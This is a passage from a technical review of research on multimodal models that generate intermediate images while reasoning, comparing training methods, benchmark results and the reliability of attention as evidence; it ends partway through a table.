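Ignoring the picture works only if the text already contains the right state. That is plausible for a maze, but less so for the tasks where drawing helps most.

The second stage reduces generation errors through reinforcement learning. The model receives a correct chain that stops just after a drawing instruction, and it draws 16 versions of the next image. The judge compares each with the correct image and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The method then scores each version relative to the rest of its group:

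advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If the judge accepts 4 of the 16 images, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted images get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the denoising steps that led to accepted images more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all 16 images pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that example.

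### How much of the gain comes from the method

The table compares BAGEL's accuracy before training and after each stage. It also includes Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no special training on the puzzles, for comparison.

| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Changing a scene | Bouncing ball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL before training | 16.67% | 10.13% | 45.33% | 29.33% | 25.37% |
| After stage one | 43.65% | 67.09% | 87.67% | 70.33% | 67.19% |
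| After stage two | 50.00% | 70.57% | 90.67% | 72.67% | 70.98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.71% | 97.47% | 93.33% | 77.33% | 88.46% |

The average rose by 45.6 points, of which 41.8 came in the first stage. We can't credit all of this gain to the corrupted images, because the model was also practising the puzzles. Separating the two effects would require a version of BAGEL trained only on the correct chains. Li and colleagues describe such a dataset, with about 7,400 to 8,000 correct chains per puzzle, but they report no results for a model trained on it alone. The first-stage training set is exactly twice as large for every puzzle, which suggests that it contains each correct chain and a corrupted version of it.

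ThinkMorph made very large gains on grid navigation through ordinary training on puzzles, without any corrupted images. Much of MoTiF's first-stage gain could have come from the same kind of practice. MoTiF also has no version trained on the same puzzles in text alone, so its results don't establish how much the drawings contributed.

The second stage is easier to assess because the scores after stage one provide a baseline. On a separate test of single steps, the judge accepted 70.9% of drawings, up from 64.7%, while the share of acceptable text steps hardly changed, from 65.5% to 64.5%. Because the drawing reward came from this kind of judge, some of the improvement in drawing could be specific to that judge. Puzzle accuracy avoids this problem because the correct answers are known. It rose on all four puzzles, but only by 3.8 points on average, and the percentages imply test sets of only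 about 75 to 126 puzzles each. A gain that small could be partly due to chance or further training.

It is therefore reasonable to think that MoTiF reduces generation errors, but it is still unclear whether corrupted images teach a model to catch its own mistakes. The researchers also inserted the training errors themselves, and a model that notices an inserted wrong image might still miss a subtle mistake in its own drawing, such as one extra apple.

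### Why rewarding the answer can leave false images in place

Li and colleagues reject the simpler approach of rewarding the model whenever its final answer is correct, because a model can reach the right answer through false intermediate steps, which the reward would then reinforce.

The strength of the incentive to draw correctly depends on a difference between two probabilities:

incentive = P(right answer | correct image) − P(right answer | false image)

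Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time after a correct image and 75% of the time after a false one, perhaps because it relies mostly on the original photograph. A correct image then raises its chance of a reward by only 5 percentage points, and it still earns the full reward after three-quarters of its false images. If the model ignores its drawings altogether, it has no incentive to draw correctly. Two errors can also cancel out, as when a model draws the blue stool white, misreads it as blue and gives the right answer.

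MoTiF's own results suggest this happens. On the puzzles about changing a scene, the judge accepted only 58.7% of the drawings after both stages, yet the model answered 90.7% of the questions correctly. The judge examined single drawings made after a correct chain, so the two figures come from different tests. The judge may also have rejected drawings for faults that didn't affect the answer. Even so, the gap is large enough that many correct answers probably came with a faulty picture.

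### Rewarding text and images together

*Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents BRAID, a method that keeps the reward for a correct answer and adds a separate reward for each image. It also starts from BAGEL. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 20,000 chains of text and images, then applied reinforcement learning with 15,200 questions, about a third of which it had already been trained on.

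For each question, the model produces eight complete chains. Every step in a chain shares the advantage earned by its final answer. If four of the eight chains are right, each step in those four gets +1 and each step in the others gets −1, whether or not that particular step was sound. GPT-5.2 then scores every image from 1 to 10 on four criteria:

- whether the model chose a suitable operation and carried it out correctly
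- whether the image is faithful to the original picture
- whether it adds correct information that helps with the question
- how unlikely it is to mislead a reader

The method standardizes these scores and adds them to the image's advantage. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce images with a high total and less likely to produce those with a low one. The method can therefore penalize a false image even in a successful chain.

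Hu and colleagues report the comparison that is missing for MoTiF, along with two partial versions of their method.

| Version | VSTAR | SAT | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 57.6% | 44.7% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8% | 49.7% | 62.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on text only | 62.4% | 54.3% | 62.1% |
| Text and images, rewarded only for the answer | 63.9% | 56.0% | 62.7% |
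| Text and images, with a score for each image | 68.4% | 58.7% | 65.2% |

BRAID scored 5.7 points higher than BAGEL, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 2.5 of those points. Rewarding only the final answer added just 0.7 points to the fine-tuned model's score, even though the reward also changed how the model drew. Adding image scores to the reward brought the gain over fine-tuning to 3.2 points. This supports the argument that a correct answer is a weak signal of image quality.

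The reported accuracy depends heavily on the training settings. When the researchers updated the model on all the sampled chains at once instead of in two batches, the full method averaged only 61.9%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. The partial versions used the settings chosen for the full method and might have done better with their own. The comparison also doesn't show that drawing is worthwhile, because Qwen2.5-VL, a model of the same size that answered without generating images, scored 77.0% on VSTAR.

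BRAID's total gain is far smaller than MoTiF's, but the two figures aren't comparable because MoTiF's models were tested on the same puzzles they had practised, while BRAID's seven benchmarks cover a wider range of questions. MoTiF also compares each drawing with a correct image, which a program can easily produce for a maze but not for an ordinary photograph. BRAID's judge works without a correct image, so it can handle photographs, but it has to recognise false details by itself. GPT-5.2 scored 66.0% on VSTAR, while the model it helped to train scored 68.4%.

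An example from VSTAR shows that a model can answer correctly despite both kinds of error. The task was to identify the licence plate of a police van, OU68 EPD, and all three versions trained with reinforcement learning chose the correct option. According to Hu and colleagues, the version trained only on text drew a distorted picture and then reasoned from things that weren't there, while the version without image scores added invented details. The full method drew a more faithful picture with a box around the plate.

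The model still misread the plate. In one attempt, it wrote that the plate matched "OU688EPO", and in another it wrote that the number 68 appeared twice. BRAID scores each image separately but rewards text only for the final answer, so both misreadings would have earned the full reward in training.

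## When the model trusts its own image over the original

The model in the white stool example answered from its own drawing even though the photograph was still in its context. To find out how much models rely on their drawings, researchers remove or replace a drawing partway through a chain and check whether the answer changes. They also measure *attention*, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. For each new token, these weights add up to 1.

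### Finishing or aborting the same image

*Model Guides You How to Draw* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models built on BAGEL that draw while solving mathematics problems. BAGEL-Canvas, from the MathCanvas project, was trained on geometric diagrams, and Bagel-Zebra-CoT was trained on a broader collection of chains of text and images.

Whenever a model began an image, the researchers continued its reasoning from that point in two ways. In one, the model finished the image and went on reasoning. In the other, they stopped the image and the model went on in text. They called the image helpful if only the continuation with the image reached the right answer, harmful if only the one without it did, and neutral if both did.

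With BAGEL-Canvas on MathVision, a collection of math problems with pictures, 27.1% of cases were helpful and 25.5% were harmful, a net gain of only 1.6 points. No label covers cases where both continuations failed, so the percentages may include only cases where at least one succeeded. If so, the helpful and harmful shares of all images would be smaller.

The effect also varied between attempts at the same problem. Gao and colleagues sampled 16 chains for each problem and found both helpful and harmful ones on 40.5% of problems. No problem had a harmful image in every chain. They conclude that a system has to judge each image in the context of the reasoning so far, because the problem alone doesn't determine whether drawing will help.

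Chance could produce much of this pattern. A model picks its words partly at random, so two continuations can end in different answers even if the image has no influence. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem with or without the image, the image will seem to help in 25% of all pairs and to harm in another 25%. A fairer test would also run the same continuation twice, with the same input, and count how often the answer changed.

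### From a false figure to a wrong answer

In one example from WeMath, another set of mathematics problems, BAGEL-Canvas redrew the given figure as an irregular polygon whose sides didn't close. After that, 92% of the tokens it wrote attended more to the drawing than to the original figure, and the difference was largest early in the text. The model then reasoned from an edge that existed only in its drawing, ignored the angle in the question, and gave a wrong answer.

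The attention imbalance isn't specific to errors, so it may not explain the error here. When Gao and colleagues averaged over all samples from three benchmarks, the generated image again received more attention than the input. A helpful drawing would presumably receive a lot of attention too.

In another of their examples, a point on the longest side of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 divides the triangle into two with equal perimeters, and the task is to find the area of one of them. BAGEL-Canvas correctly worked out that the point lies 2 units from one end, so the area is two-fifths of the whole triangle's 6, or 2.4. But before finishing, it drew a picture, then wrote that the sides of length 3 and 4 were equal and answered 4√3, about 6.9, which is more than the area of the whole triangle. When the researchers aborted the drawing, the model continued from its earlier result and answered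 correctly.

They describe two ways such drawings go wrong. In *intent vacancy*, the model starts drawing without first writing a clear plan. The triangle is probably an example, since the text before the drawing was a calculation that mentioned no picture. In *perception drift*, the drawing departs from the input, as when BAGEL-Canvas turned a 3 × 3 lattice into a 2 × 2 pattern with extra polygons. Across the two models, they attribute roughly 15% to 23% of errors to generated pictures that were wrong or redundant.

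### A gate that stops some drawings early

Their remedy, called AdaViG, decides whether to continue an image after 5 of its 50 denoising steps. At that point the picture is still mostly noise, so nobody could check it for mistakes. The method measures what the generator is attending to instead. Let m(S) be the share of attention that the tokens of the emerging image give to a group of tokens S, averaged over the image. The two measures are

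intent = m(written text) / [m(written text) + m(input image)]

fidelity = m(features of the input image)

BAGEL stores an input picture both as features for understanding it and as a compressed version that preserves fine detail. Intent counts both forms, while fidelity counts only the features.

AdaViG aborts an image only if its intent and fidelity scores are both below their thresholds, which are 0.6 for intent and 0.01 for fidelity in BAGEL-Canvas, and 0.5 and 0.04 in Bagel-Zebra-CoT. The triangle drawing scored 0.42 for intent and 0.007 for fidelity, so AdaViG aborted it. A drawing for a different problem had a similar intent score, 0.41, but AdaViG let it continue because its fidelity score was 0.016. After an abort, the program discards the partial image and the model continues in text.

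Because intent is a ratio, it can be high even when the generator gives almost no attention to the text or the input image. If the text received 0.2% of the attention and the input image 0.1%, intent would be 0.67 and the gate would fail to stop the drawing.

The table shows accuracy with and without the gate.

| Test | BAGEL-Canvas | With the gate | Bagel-Zebra-CoT | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
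| DynaMath | 42.3% | 48.0% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| WeMath | 35.3% | 38.8% | 34.5% | 38.1% |
| MathVerse | 55.8% | 58.4% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| MathVista (geometry) | 77.9% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.0% | 26.2% | 16.7% | 18.9% |

Accuracy rose on every test, by 2.2 to 5.7 points. The gate also cut the computation for drawing by 25% to 91% and the total time per problem by 15% to 46%.

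The researchers chose the thresholds on 304 MathVision problems and kept them fixed on the five tests in the table, none of which is MathVision. Some indirect overlap is possible, because *DynaMath* (2024) created 227 of its 501 seed questions from existing datasets. Overfitting seems a minor concern, though, because there are only two thresholds per model, and varying them moved BAGEL-Canvas's MathVista accuracy only between 80.3% and 81.2%. The researchers report two different scores for one of those settings, 81.2% and 80.7%, so differences of half a point are probably noise. The main results come from a single random seed and have no error bars.

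### How much the gate's choices matter

The best evidence that the gate aborts the right images is that it outperforms aborting the same share at random. On MathVista, it aborted 29% of BAGEL-Canvas's images and scored 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for random aborting. On DynaMath, it aborted 83% and scored 48.0%, compared with 42.8%. A stricter version, which aborted an image if either measure was low, did worse than having no gate.

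BAGEL-Canvas's gain on DynaMath is harder to explain. The model starts only about 0.3 images per problem, and the gate aborts 83% of them, leaving roughly 5 finished images per 100 problems. On the remaining problems the model reasons only in text, so its score should be about the same as without any images. Yet it scored 5.2 points higher than the better of two text-only versions. For the images to explain that gain, nearly every finished one would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

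Bagel-Zebra-CoT's result on WeMath has a similar problem. Aborting an image after 5 steps saves 90% of its computation, so the reported saving of 91% implies that the gate aborted practically every image. The gated model should then have matched the text-only version, but it scored 38.1%, compared with 32.5% for the text-only version. Some of the gain must come from something other than keeping the good images, perhaps differences in how the researchers ran the versions.

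A later study suggests that such differences can be larger than the effect of the gate. In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran BAGEL-Canvas on what appear to be the same 208 MathVista geometry problems. It scored 82.7% with drawing and 83.7% with text alone, both higher than the 81.3% that Gao and colleagues obtained with their gate.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. For each model and benchmark, they used ten labelled questions to choose between answering at once, reasoning in text and drawing. Average accuracy over 14 combinations of model and benchmark rose from 60.7%, when the models always drew, to 65.1%. Choosing once per benchmark can already avoid some of the harm, although the value of an image may depend on the particular chain.

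### Removing ThinkMorph's images

ThinkMorph's developers reported large gains from letting the model draw images while reasoning. *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the model without those images. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 70.63% with the drawings and 69.90% without them, and replacing them with random noise made similarly little difference. But on VSTAR, the text ThinkMorph generated after an image attended almost entirely to that image and largely ignored the original photograph, whatever the image showed.

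Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with tighter control, keeping the text that ThinkMorph had written before drawing and changing only the image. The table compares the two studies on the tests that both used.

| Test | Li and colleagues: with images | Without | Lu and colleagues: with images | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP (grid navigation) | 75.8% | 73.3% | 72.2% | 24.2% |
| VSTAR (small objects) | 67.0% | 64.9% | 58.1% | 64.9% |
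| VisPuzzle (jigsaws) | 77.5% | 76.3% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| BLINK (jigsaws) | 66.0% | 68.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| MMVP (visual details) | 78.3% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 74.8% |

Both studies found that the images made little difference on jigsaws, visual details and charts, but their results on navigation conflict completely. In the later study, navigation accuracy fell by 48 points without the image, and was between 20% and 27% when the image was replaced with a blank canvas, random noise or a copy of the input.

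Part of the conflict may come from the prompts. Lu and colleagues used the prompt format from ThinkMorph's training because, with a standard testing program, the model could repeat the worked example in the prompt instead of solving the test map. Their result is more convincing for navigation because they tested 600 mazes, compared with 120 in the earlier study, and all their ways of removing the drawn route had about the same effect. It also makes sense for the task, since a model that has drawn the route can read the moves from the picture without working them out in text.

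On VSTAR, ThinkMorph answered 124 of 191 questions correctly without drawing images in both studies. When it drew images, it answered 128 correctly in one study and 111 in the other. The studies used different settings for how strongly the prompt steers the drawing and for how the model samples its text. Such settings alone may determine whether drawing appears to help or harm.

Lu and colleagues also found that rougher images did less harm on VSTAR. Using 8 denoising steps instead of 49 raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.4%, almost the same as with no image. On navigation, where the image was necessary, 8 steps were nearly as good as 49 (69.7% against 72.2%), so an image apparently doesn't need to be polished to be useful.

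### Images that confirm a wrong choice

A model may draw an image after it has chosen an answer. In a jigsaw example from Li and colleagues, ThinkMorph had to choose which of two pieces completed a picture of a person. It chose the wrong piece because the arm and vest seemed to continue across the gap. It then drew the completed puzzle to check its choice, and wrote that the piece "seamlessly fits" and that the shirt and vest connected smoothly.

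The check was worthless because the drawing depended on the answer it was meant to test. A generator asked to show a piece in place will usually produce a continuous picture, whether or not the piece belongs there. In a second jigsaw, the generated image blurred the boundary between the pieces and hid the breaks that would have revealed the mistake. This is the visual equivalent of snowballing, in which the generator produces plausible support for a false statement already in the context.

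Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph had already written its answer before drawing in 41% of the BLINK jigsaws and 28% of the MMVP questions, and that it kept that answer 98% of the time. On the same jigsaws, the model gave the same answer without the image 95% of the time, so most of its wrong answers would have remained without the drawing. The greater danger is that a person reading the chain will take the drawing for independent evidence.

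Drawings can also mislead by directing the model to the wrong part of a scene. When asked whether a tennis player was about to swing left or right, ThinkMorph drew a box around the racket and judged the direction from the racket alone. A version that reasoned only in text also considered the player's feet, torso and shoulders, and answered correctly.

In other cases, a box helped. One question was about the colour of a scarf on a small, distant figure in a yellow jacket. ThinkMorph drew a box around the figure and correctly answered green, while the text-only version confused the scarf with the jacket and answered yellow.

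### Teaching a text-only model with images

That text-only version is the result of a training method that Li and colleagues call Visual-OPSD. It uses *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are copies of ThinkMorph, but the teacher receives extra images. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes a solution in text. If it starts an image, the program closes the image immediately.
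2. The teacher receives the same problem together with the intermediate images from the training example. It writes nothing, but computes its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's solution.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities at one point and M is their average, the method reduces

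½ · KL(T ‖ M) + ½ · KL(S ‖ M)

averaged over the solution, where KL is the divergence introduced earlier. In a jigsaw, for example, the teacher has a picture of the completed puzzle and may give a high probability to "third" where the student was about to write "second". The student learns to prefer "third" from the original pieces alone. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, as a running average.

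The student averaged 74.03% on the nine benchmarks, compared with 70.63% for ThinkMorph with drawing. It gained most on navigation (75.8% to 85.8%) and the two jigsaw tests (77.5% to 86.0% and 66.0% to 77.3%), which resemble tasks in its training data. On VSTAR it scored 2.1 points lower than ThinkMorph with images, which is consistent with the scarf example.

The student was also 14.3 times faster, taking 10.0 seconds per problem instead of 142.8. Most of the speedup comes from not generating images, and ThinkMorph can skip its images without further training. The student's replies were also less than half as long. The fairest measure of what the distillation added is therefore the 4.13-point accuracy gain over ThinkMorph without images.

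As a control, the researchers repeated the training with random noise in place of the teacher's images. This lowered the student's average score by 5.75 points, to 64.15%, because the student started as ThinkMorph, which scored 69.90% without images. The researchers report a gain of 0.40 points because they compare the result with a version of the original BAGEL that they had trained on written solutions. The control shows that the content of the images matters, but also that the 10-point gap between the two students is partly due to damage from the noise.

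Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that learning to draw gives a model knowledge that its finished drawings fail to convey. The experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because the teacher's images came from the training examples and its prompt described them as steps toward the correct answer. The student was therefore learning from reference images, not from ThinkMorph's own drawings. A teacher that received the same partial solutions in words might have taught it just as well.

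### Small averages and large changes

The studies seem to disagree about whether generated images matter, but their measures are different. The change in average accuracy is

share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

so it is close to zero if the images change nothing, and also if they correct and spoil equal numbers of answers. The 0.73-point difference for ThinkMorph fits either explanation. Only a comparison of individual problems can distinguish them.

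On some tests, the generated images rarely changed the model's answers. Lu and colleagues found that ThinkMorph gave the same answer with and without its image on 95% to 97% of questions in the two jigsaw tests and MMVP. When they had it redraw each image from different random noise, the answers agreed on 93% to 98% of questions, so removing the image changed the answers about as often as redrawing it did.

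Other models changed many more answers. Bagel-Zebra-CoT gave the same answer with and without drawing on only 46% to 79% of questions, depending on the benchmark, even where its accuracy hardly changed. When BAGEL-Canvas had to work without images, its score changed by no more than about a point on three of the tests Gao and colleagues used, although they counted many cases on MathVision where images helped or hurt. Gains and losses that cancel out could plausibly explain the small changes in accuracy, but some answers would also change if the models simply answered again.

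In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the image is deliberately wrong. They gave 1,200 problems to four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model asked for an edit to the picture, such as an extra line or a highlighted object, and a separate program returned the edited image. In one condition, the program returned a natural-looking image with errors relevant to the task. Depending on the model, this changed 32.7% to 54.2% of answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.5 points. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or been offset by changes in the other direction.

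They also compared the normal edits with a condition in which the model planned an edit but received no image. When the program failed to carry out the edit properly, the returned image spoiled more answers than it corrected, by 6.1 points on flat diagrams and 9.3 points on three-dimensional scenes. When the edit was fully correct, the net effect ranged from −1.2 to +0.9 points across problem types. Correct images mostly avoided the harm but added little benefit, much like the real crops in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

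A model can be sensitive to an image that doesn't help it. ThinkMorph scored 81.3% on MMVP with its own drawings, 81.0% without them, and 73.0% when random noise replaced them. An experiment that only removed the drawings would suggest that they don't matter on this test, but a bad enough image can still mislead the model.

### What attention can and cannot prove

Researchers have argued about what attention weights mean since before current language models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights in earlier text models often correlated poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and that the results don't rule out useful information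 in the weights.

One reason for caution is in the calculation itself. The output of an attention step is

output = Σ weight × value

where the value is the information a token contributes. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. *Focus Matters* (2026) found this effect in vision-language models, where the parts of an image with the least attention could still have a disproportionate influence. An original photograph that receives little attention may therefore still affect the answer.

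High attention to something doesn't guarantee that a model uses it correctly, either. In *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), models sometimes attended to the right region of a picture and still described it wrongly. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined 448 attention heads, the separate units that compute attention weights. It compared how strongly each head attended to a particular name with the effect of disabling that head. The rank correlation was 0.01, so the weights didn't predict which heads mattered, although they predicted fairly well which layers did.

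Interventions give stronger evidence. The simplest is to block attention to the image and check whether the answer changes. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this test measures how much worse a model does without a pathway, but not whether the model normally uses it. A complementary test, called *causal patching*, replaces the model's internal representation of one image with its representation of another. If replacing the representation of a blue stool with that of a white one changes the answer from blue to white, the answer depends on that representation.

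*How and What to Imagine?* offers the clearest comparison between how much a model attends to its own image and how much that image affects its accuracy. The researchers trained BAGEL to answer questions about two photographs of a room by first drawing a panorama. After ordinary training, 63.6% of the model's visual attention while answering went to the panorama and the rest to the photographs. Yet when the researchers let the model draw the panorama but hid it while the model answered, accuracy barely changed.

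They then trained another version with a method called View Dropout, which hides part of one photograph when the model answers, but not when it generates the panorama. The model therefore has to use the panorama to recover the missing part. Hiding the panorama now lowered accuracy substantially on most of the tests, so this version depended on it much more, even though the panorama's share of attention had risen only slightly, to 65.2%.

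By this standard, the 92% figure in the polygon example and the attention measurements on ThinkMorph suggest that a model may be relying on its drawing, but they don't prove it. The objection applies less to AdaViG's gate, which uses attention only to predict which images will be harmful. For that purpose, attention has to correlate with the harm but doesn't have to cause it.

View Dropout also raised average accuracy on five tests with real photographs, from 37.6% to 40.0%. It does so by making the model depend on its drawing, but it doesn't make the drawing more accurate. If the generator gets the room wrong, a model trained this way would have more trouble ignoring the mistake.

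## How errors grow over several generated images

A model that solves a maze by drawing may redraw it after every move, usually starting from its previous drawing. A mistake in one drawing can then carry over into all the later ones, and each new drawing can add another.

### The chance that a whole chain is right

The numbers in this part are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a generator draws each step correctly 90% of the time, and an error at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that five drawings in a row are correct is

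0.9⁵ = 0.59

Now suppose a checker examines each drawing, catches half of the wrong ones and never rejects a correct one. The generator redraws a rejected picture once, and the redraw succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that a step ends with a correct picture is then

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945

and the chance for all five steps is 0.945⁵ = 0.75. An improvement of 4.5 percentage points per step raises the result for the whole chain by 16 points.

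The model also has to read each drawing. If drawing and reading are each correct 90% of the time, a chain of five unchecked drawings has ten chances to fail, and only about 35% of chains (0.9¹⁰) are free of errors.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, because some scenes are hard to draw at every step and others are easy throughout. The accuracy of a chain therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, as well as on the average accuracy of a single step. If all the wrong drawings fell in the same tenth of the chains, 90% of chains would have no errors, compared with only 50% if no chain had more than one wrong drawing.

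One error can also cause others, as when false statements snowball in text. If each step is 90% accurate when all earlier steps are correct, the share of five-step chains with no errors stays at 59%, because snowballing only affects chains that already contain an error. But snowballing does make recovery less likely. A model that notices a misplaced car in its second picture can still reach the right answer, but a model that draws three more pictures around the misplaced car probably won't.

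Dependence also makes checking less useful. A generator that failed because it can't draw a certain scene will probably fail again if given the same instruction. If a redraw succeeds only 30% of the time, checking raises the share of perfect chains from 59% to 64%, rather than to 75%.

### Puzzles that take one to five steps

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*, tested how models cope as the number of steps grows. They wrote programs that generate five kinds of puzzle:

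- *Form Board*: choose the pieces that together fill an outline without gaps or overlaps.
- *Hinge Folding*: find how far to turn each hinge in a chain of shapes so that the chain forms a given silhouette.
- *Paper Fold*: work out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet.
- *Rush Hour*: move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park.
- *Sliding Puzzle*: slide the tiles of a scrambled photograph back into place.

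A puzzle's level, from 1 to 5, is the smallest number of steps that solves it. There are 30 puzzles of each kind at each level, and the programs also produce a correct picture of every step in the solution. The researchers avoided layouts that a model could describe with a few coordinates, since text already works well on small grids. In Rush Hour, for example, the cars stand at odd angles and don't line up with a grid.

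The models that answered in text were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and a large version of Qwen3-VL. Those that drew pictures as they reasoned were Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Emu3.5. All seven date from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released several newer models, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

Gemini 3 Pro did best overall, and the image-drawing versions of Gemini often scored lower than their text-only counterparts. The comparison is most direct for Gemini 2.5, because one model produced both sets of answers. Its answers without pictures counted as the text version, and those with pictures counted as the drawing version. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Image are separate models, so drawing may not be the only difference between them.

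Accuracy fell as the puzzles got longer, and at Level 5 every model scored at or below chance. For Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, chance was the probability that six random moves reach the goal at some point. The models often stopped after fewer than six moves, so a score below chance doesn't mean that they chose worse moves than random ones.

Compounding errors can't explain all of these failures. At Level 1, where a single step solves the puzzle, only Gemini 3 Pro reliably beat chance on tasks other than Form Board. Most of the models therefore failed before errors could accumulate. The scores are also imprecise because each level has only 30 puzzles. A model that solves 10 of them could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 51%.

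It is easier to see how accuracy changes with length in a model trained on Rush Hour, because it starts from a perfect score. Zeller and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 200 puzzles per level, once with text alone and once with a method called Mirage. Mirage has the model insert numerical representations of an image between its words, without producing a visible picture.

| Moves needed | Text only | With Mirage |
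|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 10.0% |

The internal images made no consistent difference, and the two columns never differ by more than four puzzles. Scores in both columns fall much faster as the puzzles get longer than they would if every move had the same independent chance of being right. In that case, a score of 93.3% on two-move puzzles would imply 96.6% per move and therefore 84% on five-move puzzles, but the text-only version solved only 16.7% of those. Longer puzzles evidently make each move harder to find, probably because more cars block one another and the model has to plan further ahead.

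Two video generators, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, also attempted Rush Hour by producing a film of the cars driving out. Neither beat chance at any level. Veo cost $3.20 per puzzle, more than 21 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

### Correct pictures and conflicting moves

The models could plan the moves when they didn't have to work from a picture. Zeller and colleagues described each Rush Hour puzzle in text, giving the position, size and direction of every car. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then solved about as many puzzles as people who had the picture, even though the text version requires calculating whether cars will collide. The comparison group was only five doctoral students, two of whom had helped lead the study.

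To separate generation errors from reading errors, the researchers replaced the models' own images with reference images of every step. A model that still fails with correct images must be misreading them or failing to use them.

The effect of correct reference images depended on the puzzle. On Form Board, they raised the accuracy of both Gemini drawing models far above chance and above that of the text versions, so generation errors had been the main obstacle. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, they only brought the drawing models up to about the level of the text versions. On Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, accuracy still didn't reliably exceed chance.

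That last result is strong evidence of reading errors because the reference images contain the solution. A model that compared each picture of the car park with the next could see which car had moved and in which direction. Supplying the pictures one at a time made no major difference, so the errors weren't simply caused by receiving several at once. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which reasoned in text, gained much more from the reference images than the drawing models did, so generating pictures and using them seem to be separate skills.

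Zeller and colleagues also checked whether the moves a model drew matched the moves it wrote. They used a program to extract the moves from sequences of generated Rush Hour images, then compared the puzzles solved in images with those solved in text. Even at Level 1, about half of the solved puzzles were solved in only one of the two formats. The models solved more one-move puzzles only in images than only in text, but they did much better in text from Level 2 onward. Gemini 3 Pro Image had nearly twice the text accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but its image and text results differed on a larger share of puzzles.

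Some of this disagreement would occur by chance. If two independent attempts each solve two-thirds of the puzzles, then half of the puzzles solved by at least one attempt will be solved by only one. Comparing two attempts in text would show how much disagreement to expect by chance. The reversal between Level 1 and Level 2 is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that the model could use generated images to show a single move but not to carry out a plan.

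The pictures got worse as a chain went on. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image changed the shapes of objects from one picture to the next, and added or lost pieces. Gemini 3 Pro Image often drew the easier Rush Hour puzzles accurately, but on harder ones it added exits, moved cars in impossible directions, and made cars appear or vanish. The mistakes accumulated, and later pictures didn't correct them. These observations come from inspecting random samples, so they don't provide an error rate per step that could replace the 10% in the example.

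Common remedies such as more reasoning, worked examples, image tools and a search through 57 versions of the prompt also left accuracy on Rush Hour roughly unchanged, especially on the longer puzzles.

### Correct images that interfere with later text

A long chain of images may cause trouble even when every image is correct. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, measured this with chains from Zebra-CoT, the collection of text and images on which Bagel-Zebra-CoT was trained. They took the correct written solution to a problem and computed how well a model predicted it, with and without the images that belonged between the steps. The measure was the loss, which is

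loss = −log P(correct next token)

averaged over the text. A positive gap between the loss with images and the loss without them means that the images made the correct text less probable.

The average gap was 0.38 with three images in the chain, 2.19 with five, 5.15 with seven and 5.99 with nine. The gap also grew within each chain. In problems about checkers, it was 0.02 a quarter of the way through the text and 4.53 at the end.

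The researchers then placed each correct image on a larger grey canvas, which added 50% more irrelevant area and left the useful part unchanged. The gap at the end of the chain rose from 4.53 to 5.12 for checkers, from 2.29 to 3.50 for Connect Four, and from 3.91 to 9.90 for counting objects. The grey area contained nothing false, so the extra visual material must have interfered in some other way. Pictures with wide grey borders are unusual, so unfamiliarity might explain part of the effect.

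When Yang and colleagues had the model finish the solutions itself, its accuracy changed far less than we would expect from these gaps. They supplied the first three, five or seven correct steps and kept the images, removed them, or added the grey area. With natural logarithms, a gap of 5.15 means that the correct next token became about 170 times less probable on average, which should have left the model hardly able to continue the solution.

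| Task and number of steps supplied | Images kept | Images removed | Grey area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3 | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Counting, 5 | 60% | 62% | 56% |
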